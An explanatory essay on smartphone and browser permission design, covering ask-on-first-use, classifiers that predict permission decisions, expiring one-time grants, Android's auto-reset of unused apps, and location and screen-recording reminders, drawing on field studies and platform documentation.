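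People refuse only about one prompt in six, so most of this difference probably comes from requests they never saw. An app that asks for the microphone only when someone records a voice message never gets it from a person who doesn't send voice messages. People get this benefit even if they don't read or understand prompts. The 52% may exaggerate the benefit, because developers have less reason to keep their permission lists short now that people rarely see them, but the effect is too large for that to be the only cause.

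It is much less clear whether apps now get only the access that people want them to have. Bonné and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Wijesekera and colleagues, who recorded how apps used sensitive data on 36 people's phones before runtime prompts and showed the owners examples a week later. The owners would have blocked about a third of the uses, twice the share of requests that people refused under runtime prompts. Bonné and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable granting permissions. But the phone owners in the earlier study were judging particular uses of their data, many of which they had not known about, while a runtime prompt usually appears only before the first use.

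## Does a person's first answer fit later requests?

Ask-on-first-use works well only if the answer a person gives in one situation also suits later ones. Suppose someone allows a weather app to read their location on Monday while planning a walk. On a phone with Android 6 to 9, the app can also read it in the background on Friday night, while the person is visiting a friend. They may not mind, but if they do, the phone will keep allowing it until they notice and change the setting.

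Applying a person's first answer to later requests can cause two kinds of error. A wrong grant gives an app data that the person would have refused to share at the time of the later request. A wrong refusal withholds data they would have shared, so a feature may stop working. Wrong grants are usually worse, because a person can allow access later but cannot take back a location that an app has already sent to its servers.

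### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why one answer may not fit every request. According to the theory, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine. Whether the flow is acceptable depends on who receives the information and in what role, as well as on what the information is.

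A person's answer can also vary within a single app. Someone following directions in Google Maps expects it to read their location. They may object if it does so in the background without their knowledge, because it is then acting more like a passive listener than a navigator. Ask-on-first-use applies the same answer to both cases, because the system stores only one answer for each combination of app and permission.

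Newer phones can partly separate these cases by limiting location access to the time an app is in use. But an app can still use someone's location for advertising while they are looking at its map.

### What apps accessed in a week

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how often apps access protected resources and whether people approve. Bonné and colleagues later compared their results with this study's. The researchers lent 36 people phones running a modified version of Android 4.1 to use for a week instead of their own. The recruitment advertisement didn't mention privacy or security. Apps received their permissions from a list at installation, and the phones recorded each time an app used one.

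The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came when the participant had no sign that the app was running. Usually the screen was off, and otherwise the app was working in the background without a notification or sound.

Many of these requests were harmless. Facebook's app, for example, sometimes checked the network connection almost five times a second. But requests that exposed sensitive data were just as likely to be invisible. Apps obtained a participant's location, text messages or browsing history about 5,100 times a day, and 77% of these accesses were invisible.

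The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants reviewed 423 of these cases and said whether they would have blocked the access. They wanted to block 35% of the requests, and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. They wanted to block 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of those from invisible ones. The most common reason was that the request seemed irrelevant to what the app did.

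Participants used a screenshot to guess which of five options an app had accessed. For the requests they later wanted to block, they were right 24% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. So they mostly objected to accesses they hadn't recognized from the screenshot.

Some participants happened to review two requests by the same app for the same permission. Their two answers agreed only 51% of the time. When the app's visibility was also the same for both requests, agreement rose to 84%. This suggests that a person's first answer barely predicts later ones unless the phone takes visibility into account.

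The 51% is hard to believe, though. If people block 35% of requests, two unrelated answers will agree about 54% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Taken literally, the result means that a person's first answer didn't help predict their second, even though some people allow almost everything. The researchers had chosen screenshots to cover many apps and permissions, so the 51% is probably based on few pairs.

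### Why a phone can't ask every time

Even if first answers are unreliable, asking the person at every request would be impractical. Wijesekera and colleagues counted 213 sensitive permission checks per person per hour, or one every 17 seconds, day and night. Answering each one in three seconds would take more than ten minutes of every hour.

The researchers describe the figure of 213 an hour as all checks of these permissions, but it matches their count of checks that exposed data. Including checks that exposed no data would give about 480 an hour. Prompting users only when the app was visible and about to receive data would still average more than one prompt a minute over a 16-hour day.

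Grouping repeated requests helps much more. Mendes, Brandão and colleagues, in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, lent modified Android 9 phones to 93 people in Portugal in 2020 and 2021. After a participant answered a prompt, the phone reused the answer for 30 minutes whenever the same app requested the same type of data. Participants still answered about 25 prompts a day. People can manage that for a week in a study, but more than 9,000 prompts a year would make habituation very likely.

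### How often first answers were wrong

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested ask-on-first-use more directly. The researchers recruited from a research panel at the University at Buffalo and analyzed data from 131 people who had used a modified version of Android 5.1 for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone chose an access that had just happened and asked whether the participant would have allowed it. It could ask up to three times about the same combination of app, permission and visibility. Participants gave 4,224 answers and said they would have refused 60% of the requests.

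The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each person's first answer about an app and permission had been final, as in ask-on-first-use. For the median participant, the first answer matched 84.6% of later answers. Install-time permission, which allows everything, matched only 25% of the median participant's answers.

The error rate differed greatly between two groups of participants. Among the 47% who refused between 10% and 90% of requests, first answers matched only 64% of later ones. The researchers call this group Contextuals because their answers varied with the app's visibility. Among the rest, called Defaulters, first answers matched 93% of later ones. Defaulters are consistent almost by definition, since someone who refuses every request never contradicts their first answer.

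Refusing a request had no consequences in the earlier study, and participants were told so. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues therefore tested 37 people on phones that enforced their answers (*Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, 2018). Participants refused only 24% of requests, but the median participant's first answers were still wrong 20% of the time. Two-thirds of these errors were permissions wrongly granted.

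Mendes and colleagues also enforced participants' answers and got a similar result. In 15% of about 65,000 decisions, participants refused a request from an app that they had earlier allowed to use the same permission. Ask-on-first-use would have allowed these requests, which made up 45% of all those refused.

| Study | Did refusing block access? | Requests refused | How often the first answer was wrong |
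|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, 36 people | No | 35% | 49% of repeated pairs |
| 2017, 131 people | No | 60% | 15% for the median person |
| 2018, 37 people | Yes | 24% | 20% for the median person |
| 2020 to 2021, 93 people | Yes | 34% | 15% of all decisions, counting only wrong grants |

An error rate of 15% to 20% is a better estimate than the 49% from 2015, but some of these errors may have little to do with context. People can tap the wrong button, change their minds or answer without thinking, and none of these studies measured how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

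The later results also cast doubt on using app visibility as a simple solution. In the 2017 data, storing separate answers for visible and invisible requests took about 16 prompts per person instead of 12 and did not improve accuracy. In Portugal, participants refused 38% of requests from background apps and 32% of those from visible ones, a much smaller gap than in 2015.

In Portugal, people's decisions depended most on whether they expected the request. They allowed 92% of expected requests and 38% of unexpected ones. This fits contextual integrity well, but it's hard to apply on a phone, which can't observe what someone expects without asking them. Most participants were students, and more than half worked in or studied computing, so visibility may matter more to other people.

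### Predicting the answer

Another option is to ask a few questions and predict the remaining answers. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort cases into categories) to predict whether a person would allow or refuse each request. Its inputs were the permission, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, and two measures of the person's past answers. The first was how often they had refused the same app the same permission at the same level of visibility. The second was how often they had refused similar requests while a particular app was on the screen, whichever app made the request.

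Suppose someone allows a weather app to read their location when the app is on the screen but has twice refused when it was in the background. If the app was on the screen when the person was first asked, ask-on-first-use allows every later request. The classifier would probably refuse the next background request, based on the two earlier refusals.

A new user has no record, so the classifier starts with other people's answers. In the researchers' simulation, these alone correctly predicted 67% of the median person's answers. The phone would then ask about new combinations of app, permission and visibility, and the classifier would learn from the replies. After 12 answers, its accuracy reached 96.8%, compared with 84.6% for ask-on-first-use with about the same number of prompts.

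The classifier also estimated how likely each prediction was to be right. The researchers treated a probability above 60% as good enough to act on, and proposed that the phone ask the person when it was lower. After the first 12 answers, only 10 of the 131 participants had any predictions below this threshold.

For those ten, however, about 18% of predictions were uncertain. With a sensitive request every 15 seconds, asking about every uncertain one would mean a prompt about every minute and a half. The researchers suggest limiting prompts for these people, whose answers are the hardest to predict, and accepting more errors.

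The 96.8% also depends heavily on Defaulters, whose answers are easy to predict. For Contextuals, the classifier reduced errors by 43%, which implies an accuracy of about 80%. About one in five predictions would still be wrong for the people who most need something better than ask-on-first-use.

In 2018, Wijesekera and colleagues put a classifier on participants' phones and let it control access. It was right 90% of the time for the median person, compared with 80% for ask-on-first-use. When the researchers later ran a version on a computer using the same participants' answers, it reached 95%. They attribute the phone version's lower accuracy to how it learned from its first examples, which they expect can be fixed.

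### What prediction costs

Predicting people's answers can produce wrong grants that they never see. With ask-on-first-use, an app must get at least one approval before it can use someone's location. A classifier can give a new app access without asking, if it predicts from the person's answers about other apps and from other people's answers that the person would agree.

Most errors on the phones in 2018 were wrong grants. Each method's predictions of refusals were rated with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals the method caught. Ask-on-first-use scored 0.45, the classifier on the phone 0.50 and the version on the computer 0.51. For requests that people allowed, the scores were 0.73, 0.83 and 0.89, in the same order. So the classifier improved on ask-on-first-use mainly in recognizing what people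 would allow, and was only slightly better at protecting data they wanted to withhold.

Small error rates also matter when apps make so many requests. In the 2017 study, apps made a sensitive request about every six seconds. At that rate, a classifier that is wrong 3.2% of the time makes about 460 errors a day. Many would probably repeat the same mistake, but a repeated mistake about location can still reveal a person's movements throughout the day.

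Prediction also makes it harder for people to see and control what the phone is doing. The 2018 classifier refused more than 2,000 requests per person per day. To keep apps from crashing, the phone often gave them harmless substitute data, such as a recording of whale song instead of sound from the microphone. Apps rarely failed because of a refusal, but a person whose voice message contains whale song may not realize that a permission decision caused it.

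The phones had a settings screen where participants could review recent decisions and change the rules. When asked to allow an app location access only while it was in use, 35 of 37 managed it, so the controls were easy enough to use. Yet only 15 had opened the screen during the week, and only six had made any setting stricter. When an app crashed, most people restarted it, and few thought to check its permissions.

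Finally, a classifier can learn from careless answers. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts what people tap, which may differ from what they would choose after some thought. Someone who always taps "Allow" to get rid of prompts is among the easiest people to predict, and a classifier that predicted their answers perfectly would grant every request. Someone who is happy to share their data might give the same answers, so the classifier can't distinguish the two.

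People may also misunderstand the question. In a 2018 study, almost a third of participants didn't know that an answer under ask-on-first-use applies to later requests, and many thought it covered only that session or that single request. The researchers excluded four other people after interviews revealed that they had misinterpreted the study's prompts. Without interviews, a phone in ordinary use would learn from such people's answers.

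The consequences of refusing probably affect people's answers too. The 2018 classifier started with answers from the 2017 study, whose participants lost nothing by refusing and refused more than twice as often as those in the 2018 study. The two groups differed in other ways, but answers to a hypothetical question are a doubtful starting point for decisions that can disable a feature.

Under ask-on-first-use, a careless tap on "Allow" affects one app and one permission. With this kind of classifier, it can also influence predictions about other apps, including ones the person hasn't installed yet.

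## What does an expiring grant change?

Platforms can also deal with unreliable first answers by letting approvals expire. A mistaken approval then does less damage, but the person has to answer more prompts. Some grants end when the person stops using the app or web page, and others after a fixed time. Android also removes permissions from apps that nobody has used for months.

### When each grant ends

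Grants with similar labels can follow quite different rules.

| Grant | When it ends |
|---|---|
| "Allow Once" for location, iPhone | A few seconds after the app leaves the screen, or later if the app keeps tracking location in the background |
| "Only this time", Android 11 and later | A "short period" after the app leaves the screen, or when its foreground service stops |
| Location only while using the app, iPhone and Android | No end date, but access pauses when the app is not in use |
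| "Allow this time", Chrome on desktop | When the page closes, after 5 minutes in the background, or after 16 hours |
| Default for camera and microphone, Firefox and Safari | When the page closes |
| Default for location, Safari 16 on desktop | When the person moves to another page, or after 24 hours if they tick a box |

On phones, much depends on what "in use" means. In *What's New in Core Location*, the developer zntfdr summarizes a 2019 talk in which Apple defined the term. An iPhone app is in use while it is on the screen and for a few seconds afterwards. It also stays in use if it keeps tracking the phone's location in the background, with a blue indicator in the status bar. Apple still allows this, according to its 2026 documentation, if the app starts tracking while it is on the screen.

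Android's rule is similar. According to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, an app with a one-time grant can start a foreground service (a task that runs with a permanent notification) and keep its access until that service stops. Without such a service, the app loses access after a "short period", whose length Google does not give.

A copy of Android's source code hosted by the e Foundation sets a default delay of five seconds between the system ending an app's process and the one-time permission expiring. *Understanding Android's One-Time Permissions and Their Privacy Implications* (2025), a personal blog post, describes one person's test. The tester closed WhatsApp, requested the microphone again within 30 to 60 seconds and saw no new prompt. Both findings may be right, since closing an app doesn't necessarily end its process at once.

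An app on Android 10 or later that has foreground-only location access has to request background access separately. On iOS 13, according to zntfdr, an app that had requested constant access got it provisionally even if the person tapped "Allow While Using App". iOS showed the prompt for background access only when the app was about to use it.

Chrome on desktop began offering "Allow this time" for location, camera and microphone in August 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome adding temporary ‘Allow this time’ option for permissions* (2023). Android Central's *Chrome for Android will soon accept one-time permissions on websites* reported in January 2024 that Google was testing the option on phones. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* describes an exception to the five-minute limit for the camera and microphone. A site can keep using them in a background tab, which Chrome marks with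 an indicator, and the five minutes start only when the site stops using them. One tap can therefore cover a day of video meetings on the same page.

Firefox and Safari grant permissions temporarily by default. In Firefox, an approval lasts only if the person ticks a box to remember it. Safari remembers a location decision for at most one day (Harbach, 2024, *Websites Need Your Permission Too*). It offers no lasting grants for camera or microphone, according to Bruaroey's 2025 post on Mozilla's blog, *One-time permissions are here to stay!*

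### One approval, step by step

Suppose someone opens a weather app at noon and allows it to use their location once. They switch to a messaging app at 12:05, return to the weather app at 12:07, and close it at 12:10.

On an iPhone, the grant expires a few seconds after 12:05 unless the app is tracking location in the background. When the person returns, the app has to ask again before it can update the forecast for their position. Apple's *What's new in location authorization* describes almost the same case, in which someone chooses "Allow Once" and then leaves briefly to chat with a friend. If the person chooses "Allow Once" again at 12:07, that grant ends shortly after 12:10, and they have answered two prompts in ten minutes.

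On Android, the user will see a second prompt only if two minutes is longer than the "short period", and they can't know in advance whether it is. Closing the app at 12:10 ends the grant, though perhaps not immediately.

If they use a weather website in Chrome and switch to another tab, the site immediately stops receiving their location, because Chrome doesn't allow location access in the background. But the grant remains valid for five minutes. When they return at 12:07, the site can use their location again without a prompt, and the five-minute limit starts over the next time they leave. Closing the page at 12:10 ends the grant.

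The result on a phone would be different for an app that tracks runs. The app could keep recording the route while the person changes the music, so a single "Allow Once" might last for a two-hour run. The word "once" is also misleading because one grant can cover many readings. An app that reads the location every second gets 300 readings in the five minutes before 12:05.

### Permissions of unused apps

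A one-time grant helps only if the person chooses it, while Android's automatic reset also applies to standing grants and needs no action from the person.

According to Google's *App hibernation*, Android counts an app as used when someone opens it or taps its widget or one of its notifications, but not when they dismiss a notification. Android also counts an app as used when another app connects to one of its components, as happens with keyboards and password managers. An app can therefore keep its permissions even if its owner hasn't opened it for years.

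Google says only that the reset happens after "a few months". A spokesperson confirmed to The Register that the company was vague on purpose, so nobody could game the limit (*Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices*, 2021). This is a weak defense, because the same article gives a command that shows developers the exact limit on their own Android 12 phones.

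The reset removes the runtime permissions that the person granted, such as location, camera, microphone and text messages. It has the same effect as choosing "Deny" in the settings, and Android does not restore the permissions when the person opens the app again. Android 12 and later also hibernate unused apps, which stops their background work and push notifications and deletes their temporary files. According to the Android Open Source Project, a notification lists the affected apps.

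In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend permission auto-reset to Android 6 to 10 phones with Google Play services. The rollout began in December 2021 and was due to reach all of these phones by March 2022. The Register estimated that the change would affect about 2 billion devices.

By default, however, the reset covers only apps built for Android 11 or later. People can turn it on manually for older apps. This gap is unfortunate because users may well have forgotten an app that its developer abandoned before 2020.

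Android also exempts several kinds of app, including work profile apps, apps that manage a company's devices and apps that a mobile carrier needs to provide its service. Apps with no icon on the phone's app screen are exempt too, although people are especially likely to forget an app they can't see.

Other apps can ask their users for an exemption. Google suggests this for apps that people expect to work without being opened, such as those that report where family members are or communicate with a smart device. Pocketables' *How to prevent seldom used apps from losing data / stopping on Android* (2022) gives a first-hand account of a rarely opened security camera app that, without an exemption, lost its permissions and stopped sending warnings. People normally leave a security camera app unopened for months, so disuse is poor evidence that they no longer want it to work.

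The reset seems to account for few of the permissions that apps lose. In the field study by Prange and colleagues, the phones of 66 participants with Android 11 or 12 recorded 808 revocations in two weeks. The automatic reset can explain at most 32 of these (4%), because the rest affected apps that the participant had used during the study. That would still be about one permission per person per month, which adds up over a few years.

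### Which mistakes expiry can limit

The three kinds of expiry protect against different mistakes. Ending a grant when use ends stops a flashlight app from tracking its user's location after they have put the phone away. A fixed time limit is easier to predict, but it has little to do with what the person is doing. Safari's 24-hour grant may cover a second visit that the person would rather keep private, and Chrome's 16-hour limit matters only to someone who keeps the same page open all day. Removing permissions after months of disuse helps with forgotten apps, but not with an app that collects too much data and is opened every week.

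An expiring grant can't take back data that an app has already copied. Apple's *Location Services & Privacy* warns that once people allow an app or website to use their location, that app or website's own terms and privacy practices apply. If someone opens a weather app at home in the evening, one location reading may reveal where they live.

Expiry helps more when the resource keeps producing new data. If a microphone grant ends at 12:10, every later conversation is protected. Ending a contacts grant then protects very little, because an app can copy the whole address book in the first few seconds and most of the entries will be the same next year. Android offers "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera, where expiry helps most.

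The case for expiry is particularly strong for cameras and microphones in browsers. Bruaroey points out that a website with a lasting grant can switch them on without a click, so it could start recording whenever it is open in a tab. Even people who trust a video-call site may not want to rely on it never to record them by accident.

### Do people want temporary grants?

Cao and colleagues surveyed participants about permissions they had just granted, asking each time whether they would have preferred to grant the permission temporarily. Participants said yes in 24% of cases, with a range of 21% to 26% across permissions.

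People were more likely to want a temporary grant when they felt uneasy. They were comfortable with 53% of the grants they were happy to leave in place, compared with 36% of those they would have preferred to make temporary. In the study's statistical model, each step down a five-point comfort scale raised the odds of wanting a temporary grant by about half. People sometimes wanted a temporary grant even when they were comfortable, perhaps because they needed the feature only once.

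The participants' answers had no consequences for them, and the question didn't mention that they would see the prompt again after a temporary grant, so 24% is probably higher than the share who would choose one in practice.

The same study has better evidence on foreground-only location, because the roughly 11% of participants with Android 10 could actually choose it. They refused 17% of location requests, about the same as the 15% refused on older versions. But two-thirds of their grants were foreground-only, so they allowed access without that limit in only about 28% of requests, compared with 85% on older versions.

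This suggests that people mostly chose the narrower grant instead of full access, not instead of refusing. Some may have had no choice, because an app built for Android 10 that never requested background access could receive only a foreground grant. The researchers don't report how often this happened. Either way, far fewer apps ended up with background access.

There is very little evidence on how often people choose one-time grants. Cao and colleagues finished collecting data before Android 11 introduced them. Prange and colleagues could not record one-time grants directly, so they searched for apps that had gained and lost the same permission several times. They found none, but their app checked permissions only every two hours and would have missed a five-minute grant about 96% of the time.

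Harbach analyzed data from more than 100 million Chrome installations, collected before prompts included "Allow this time". People could still refuse temporarily by closing the prompt with the "x" button, which blocks the site only for that visit. Across the four most common permissions, they closed 34% of prompts and chose the permanent "Block" for 9%. This is weak evidence that people wanted to decide later, since many may have just wanted the prompt to go away. Google gives its own user research as a reason for adding the one-time option. That research found that people were often not ready to make a lasting decision because they were still working out whether the site offered them anything in return.

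### Do the extra prompts cancel out the benefit?

The main objection to expiring grants is that the extra prompts cause habituation, but a simple calculation shows why this alone isn't enough to reject them. Suppose someone will open a flashlight app 100 times and doesn't want it to know their location, but taps the wrong button one time in ten. If approvals are permanent, there is a 10% chance that the app can read their location all 100 times, which averages out to 10 times.

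Now suppose every approval lasts for one use. After a mistaken approval, the person sees the prompt again and can refuse. On an iPhone, one refusal stops further requests, so the app gets the location about 0.11 times on average (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on). If habituation makes the person approve nine out of ten requests after the first mistake, the average rises to about one, which is nine times the average without habituation but a tenth of the average with a permanent approval.

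The calculation leaves out two effects of repeated prompts. First, a person who tires of them can end them by choosing the standing grant, which gives the app the lasting access that the one-time grants had only delayed. Second, someone who answers a weather app's prompt every morning may pay less attention when an unfamiliar app requests the microphone. The second effect is probably more serious, because the person may have been right to trust the weather app all along and so gained nothing from the extra prompts.

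Nobody seems to have measured how often one-time grants lead people to give standing ones. Google warned website owners that "Allow this time" might instead make people less willing to grant permanent access. It also expected more people to allow access to try a feature. If so, some one-time grants will replace refusals, and websites will get data they would not otherwise have received.

Requesters can also make temporary grants inconvenient. Bruaroey describes how some video-call sites sent everyone without a lasting grant to a separate page that prepared them for the prompt. Such sites could tell who had a lasting grant by checking the permission's status at the start of a visit. They treated people who chose one-time access like first-time visitors at every meeting, and some sites didn't work for them at all. Google now advises but doesn't require site owners to offer the same experience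 with both kinds of grant.

Expiry can also break features by accident. CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) describes tests on Android 11 shortly before its release. When a one-time grant expired, the system sometimes shut the app down so completely that its scheduled alarms and background work also stopped. The effect was inconsistent, and Google may have changed the behavior since. A person who misses a reminder for this reason may well choose the standing grant next time, even without knowing the cause.

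Whether a one-time grant is worth the extra prompts depends mostly on how often someone uses the app. If they open it once a month, they see about 12 prompts a year, and the app can't use their location the rest of the time. If they open a weather app twice a day, a foreground-only grant is usually the better choice, because it still blocks most background access.

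## Do reminders make people reconsider a standing grant?

A reminder leaves a standing grant in place but gives the person another chance to end it. It interrupts them less often than a grant that expires after every use, and it comes when they know more than they did at the first request. Someone who gave a weather app constant access to their location in March has some experience of the app by April, and the phone may also have recorded how often the app used the permission.

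An app gets no access if the person ignores its first request, but it usually keeps its access if they ignore a reminder. Some prompts that look like reminders are renewals, which cut off the app unless the person approves it again, and Apple has used both kinds.

### Location reminders on iPhones and Android phones

Apple introduced the iPhone's reminder with iOS 8 in 2014. In a talk that year, the Apple engineer Stephen Rhee explained that people who granted constant location access would see a second dialog a few days later, but only if the app had used their location in the background. People could then choose whether to keep allowing this. The dialog included the developer's rationale from the first prompt but no figures.

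Since iOS 13, the reminder has been much more specific. According to How-To Geek's *Why Your iPhone Keeps Asking You About Background Location Use*, the reminder shows how many times the app has used the person's location in the background, over how many days, and a map of the places. The person can keep "Always Allow" or limit location access to when the app is in use. Apple's *About privacy and Location Services on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS* describes the frequency of reminders only as "from time to time". People can hide the map, but the alerts will continue without it, according to Apple's *Manage Location Services settings*.

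Android 10 introduced a milder reminder, described in the Android Open Source Project's *Background location access reminder*. When an app reads the phone's precise location in the background, Android shows a notification. It shows at most one a day, so if three apps trigger a notice, the last may come three days later. An app with "Allow all the time" access triggers a notice only the first time it uses location in the background. Apps that receive only an approximate location and most preinstalled apps never trigger one.

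Android's notice can therefore alert people to a new app that tracks them unexpectedly, but not to one that starts tracking them much more closely a year later. The iPhone's reminder can alert them to both, but it repeats a question that many people have already answered. By the end of 2019, some iPhone users were complaining that it returned every few days even though they kept choosing "Always Allow" (MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019)).

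### What the advertising industry reported

Most of the figures on the iPhone reminders come from Location Sciences, a company that checks location data for marketers. It reported that background location data fell by 68% after iOS 13, according to MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020). Fortune (2020) instead reported a 68% fall in the number of iPhone apps that track people in the background. These are different measures, because a few apps may collect most of the data.

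The company also had an interest in the result, since checking data is worth more when good data is scarce. Others in the industry disagreed. iMore's *Background location alerts on iOS 13 are cutting the flow of data* quotes Doug Chisholm, the head of Rippll, who had seen no change in the amount of data collected and sold, though he may have had customers to reassure.

Even if background data did fall by 68%, we can't attribute the whole drop to the reminders. iOS 13 also added "Allow Once" and removed the option of constant access from the first location prompt. Location Sciences reported that foreground data, which the reminders don't concern, fell by 24%. If whatever caused that drop affected background data equally, it would have reduced background data from 100 to 76, and something else would have reduced it from 76 to 32. The reminders could explain this further drop of 58%, but so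 could the new first prompt.

Some of the decline may also predate iOS 13. A few months after its release, Benoit Grouchko, who runs the advertising company Teemo, told reporters that the share of people who agreed to background tracking had fallen from nearly 100% to 50% over three years.

### A field experiment with access counts

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) tested reminders on the phones of 23 Android users for 22 days in 2014. These phones still used install-time lists but had a hidden permission manager, AppOps, which could switch off individual permissions. In the first week, the researchers only recorded what apps did. In the second, they told participants about AppOps and gave them access to it.

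In the last eight days, participants also received one full-screen notice a day about their location, contacts, calendar or call log. Each notice showed how many apps had used the data and how many times, and named three of those apps, chosen at random. A highlighted button opened AppOps, a second offered more detail, and a third was labeled "Keep sharing my location", or the equivalent for the other types of data. The researchers chose this label to emphasize what people would lose by not changing their settings, so the notices were partly meant to persuade.

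AppOps alone had a large effect. In the second week, 15 of the 23 participants restricted a total of 272 permissions. But interest faded quickly, and the share of participants who opened AppOps fell from 39% on day 10 to 4% on day 14. The notices revived interest in the last phase, when 16 participants, including five who had restricted nothing the week before, restricted another 122 permissions. They made 95 of these changes within ten minutes of opening AppOps from a notice.

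The study had no control group, so some people might have returned to AppOps without the notices. But interest in AppOps had fallen steeply before the notices began, so this is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Participants seemed content with their choices, since they restored only six permissions during the last phase. That phase lasted only eight days, though, so they may not have had time to miss a feature.

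Only 17 of the 125 individual notices (14%) led directly to a restriction. People also responded less when a second notice about the same type of data came four days after the first.

| Response | First notice (41) | Second notice (41) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the settings | 56% | 27% |
| Chose to keep sharing | 12% | 29% |
| Ignored the notice | 32% | 44% |

This looks like habituation, but there are two other possible explanations. Participants had already dealt with some of the apps that bothered them. The second notices also showed smaller numbers, because they counted only four days of accesses, while the first counted every access since the study began, at least 14 days' worth. People in the study were more likely to open the settings when the count was high.

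*Helping Smartphone Users Manage their Privacy through Nudges*, Almuhimedi's 2017 doctoral thesis, confirms that engagement falls as notices repeat. Engagement falls less if a notice contains something new, such as an app that earlier notices hadn't mentioned. This is a good argument for sending reminders when an app's behavior changes instead of on a fixed schedule.

In a field study by Liu, Andersen and colleagues (*Follow My Recommendations*, 2016), an assistant app recommended permission settings to 72 Android users, who adopted 79% of the recommendations. They then received daily notices intended to make them reconsider. They engaged with the notices but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. Perhaps the recommendations suited them, or perhaps people rarely revise a decision they made a few days ago. Either way, daily reminders seem to change few recent decisions.

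### Too many reminders: macOS Sequoia

In August 2024, people testing macOS Sequoia found a new prompt for apps that record the screen, such as screenshot tools and some video-call apps. The prompt would require users to approve each app again every week and after every restart, according to 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps* (2024).

The idea was reasonable, because an app that can record the screen may see almost anything a person does on the computer, but the prompts came too often. On Apple's developer forum, someone who used six trusted recording apps asked for an "always allow" option. Weekly prompts for six apps add up to 312 a year, not counting those after restarts. Apple had an exemption for certain apps, but the developer Craig Hockenberry pointed out that it had published no instructions for getting one. Michael Tsai's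 blog post *Sequoia Screen Recording Prompts and the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement* (2024) collected other complaints, including one from the developer Matthias Gansrigler, who compared the prompts to Windows Vista. A commenter on MacRumors had made a similar comparison about the location reminders in iOS 13.

Apple soon changed the interval to a month, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) reported. That reduced the 312 prompts to 72. The new text told people that the app wanted to "bypass the system private window picker", the macOS feature for choosing which window to share. A reader of TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* admitted not knowing what the phrase meant. The article criticized even the monthly prompts as unnecessary and bad for security. Unlike the iPhone's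 location reminder, the prompt gave people no count or record to judge by.

The monthly prompt reached the public in macOS 15.0, and it required users to renew access rather than just reminding them of it. The University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* warned that users could grant access for no more than a month at a time, and that the affected apps couldn't share the screen without it. The prompt is therefore a poor test of whether someone still agrees, because a person who is about to present in a meeting will probably approve it just to share their screen.

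Apple relaxed the rule again in macOS 15.1. It promised fewer dialogs to people who regularly use an app whose risks they have already accepted, according to release notes quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024). 9to5Mac noted that Apple didn't explain the exact rule, and that the change came after workarounds for avoiding the dialogs altogether had spread. Such workarounds are arguably worse than habituation, because someone who suppresses every prompt can't notice an important one.

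Regular use can also be a misleading sign of consent. According to Pixel Envy's *Screen Recording Alert Changes in MacOS 15.1 Beta*, many people thought Apple had added the prompts to expose spyware or monitoring by an abusive partner. The article also quotes Benjamin Brooks, who pointed out that companies install apps to record what employees do on their Macs. Such software may run all day, and if Apple counts that as regular use, the prompts will become rarer where a reminder would be most valuable.

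The exemption has stayed narrow. In 2026, a user complained in a developer-forum post titled *MDM* that Apple still reserved it for remote-desktop products and that companies couldn't approve it in advance on the Macs they manage.

### Learning, correction and annoyance

A person may restrict an app after a reminder for any of three reasons. They may not have known the app had that access. They may have known but no longer agree to it, for example because they stopped using the feature that needed it. Or they may just want the reminders to stop.

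The evidence for learning is the best of the three. All eight participants Almuhimedi and colleagues interviewed said the number of accesses had caught their attention. One of them saw that apps had used his location 4,182 times and said it felt like "being followed by my own phone". He later blocked a weather app from using his location, then removed the app. Prange and colleagues found that people had forgotten or never noticed some of their grants, and reminders should help with those too.

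But a high count doesn't necessarily mean much harm, so people can learn from it that access happens and still misjudge how much it matters. Thousands of location checks by a weather app may reveal little more about its user than one check every evening, when the user is at home. One developer commented on MacRumors that their app needed constant access for a feature that never sent the location off the phone. The iPhone's reminder would look just as alarming for this app as for one that sells the data.

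It is harder to show that reminders make people reconsider a decision they had already made. The participants in the 2014 experiment had accepted their apps' permissions as a bundle at installation, so when they restricted one, they were often making their first real decision about it. Many of their reasons were unrelated to how often apps accessed their data. In the week before the notices began, one participant turned off location for a radio app because he already knew which stations he wanted. Of the permissions that participants restricted in response to notices, 68% concerned a different type of data from the one in the notice. In those cases, the notice may mainly have prompted participants to open the settings.

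Annoyance with a reminder can lead people either to keep a grant or to revoke it. One participant tapped "Keep sharing" because she was at work, and said she would otherwise have changed the setting. An answer like this is poor evidence of renewed consent, even though a system would record it as a deliberate choice. Apple tries to avoid such answers when it asks people for a final decision on an iPhone app's provisional background access. Adam Driscoll, an Apple engineer, said in 2019 that iOS waits until the person doesn't seem busy, to reduce the chance of a "get-out-of-my-way kind of response".

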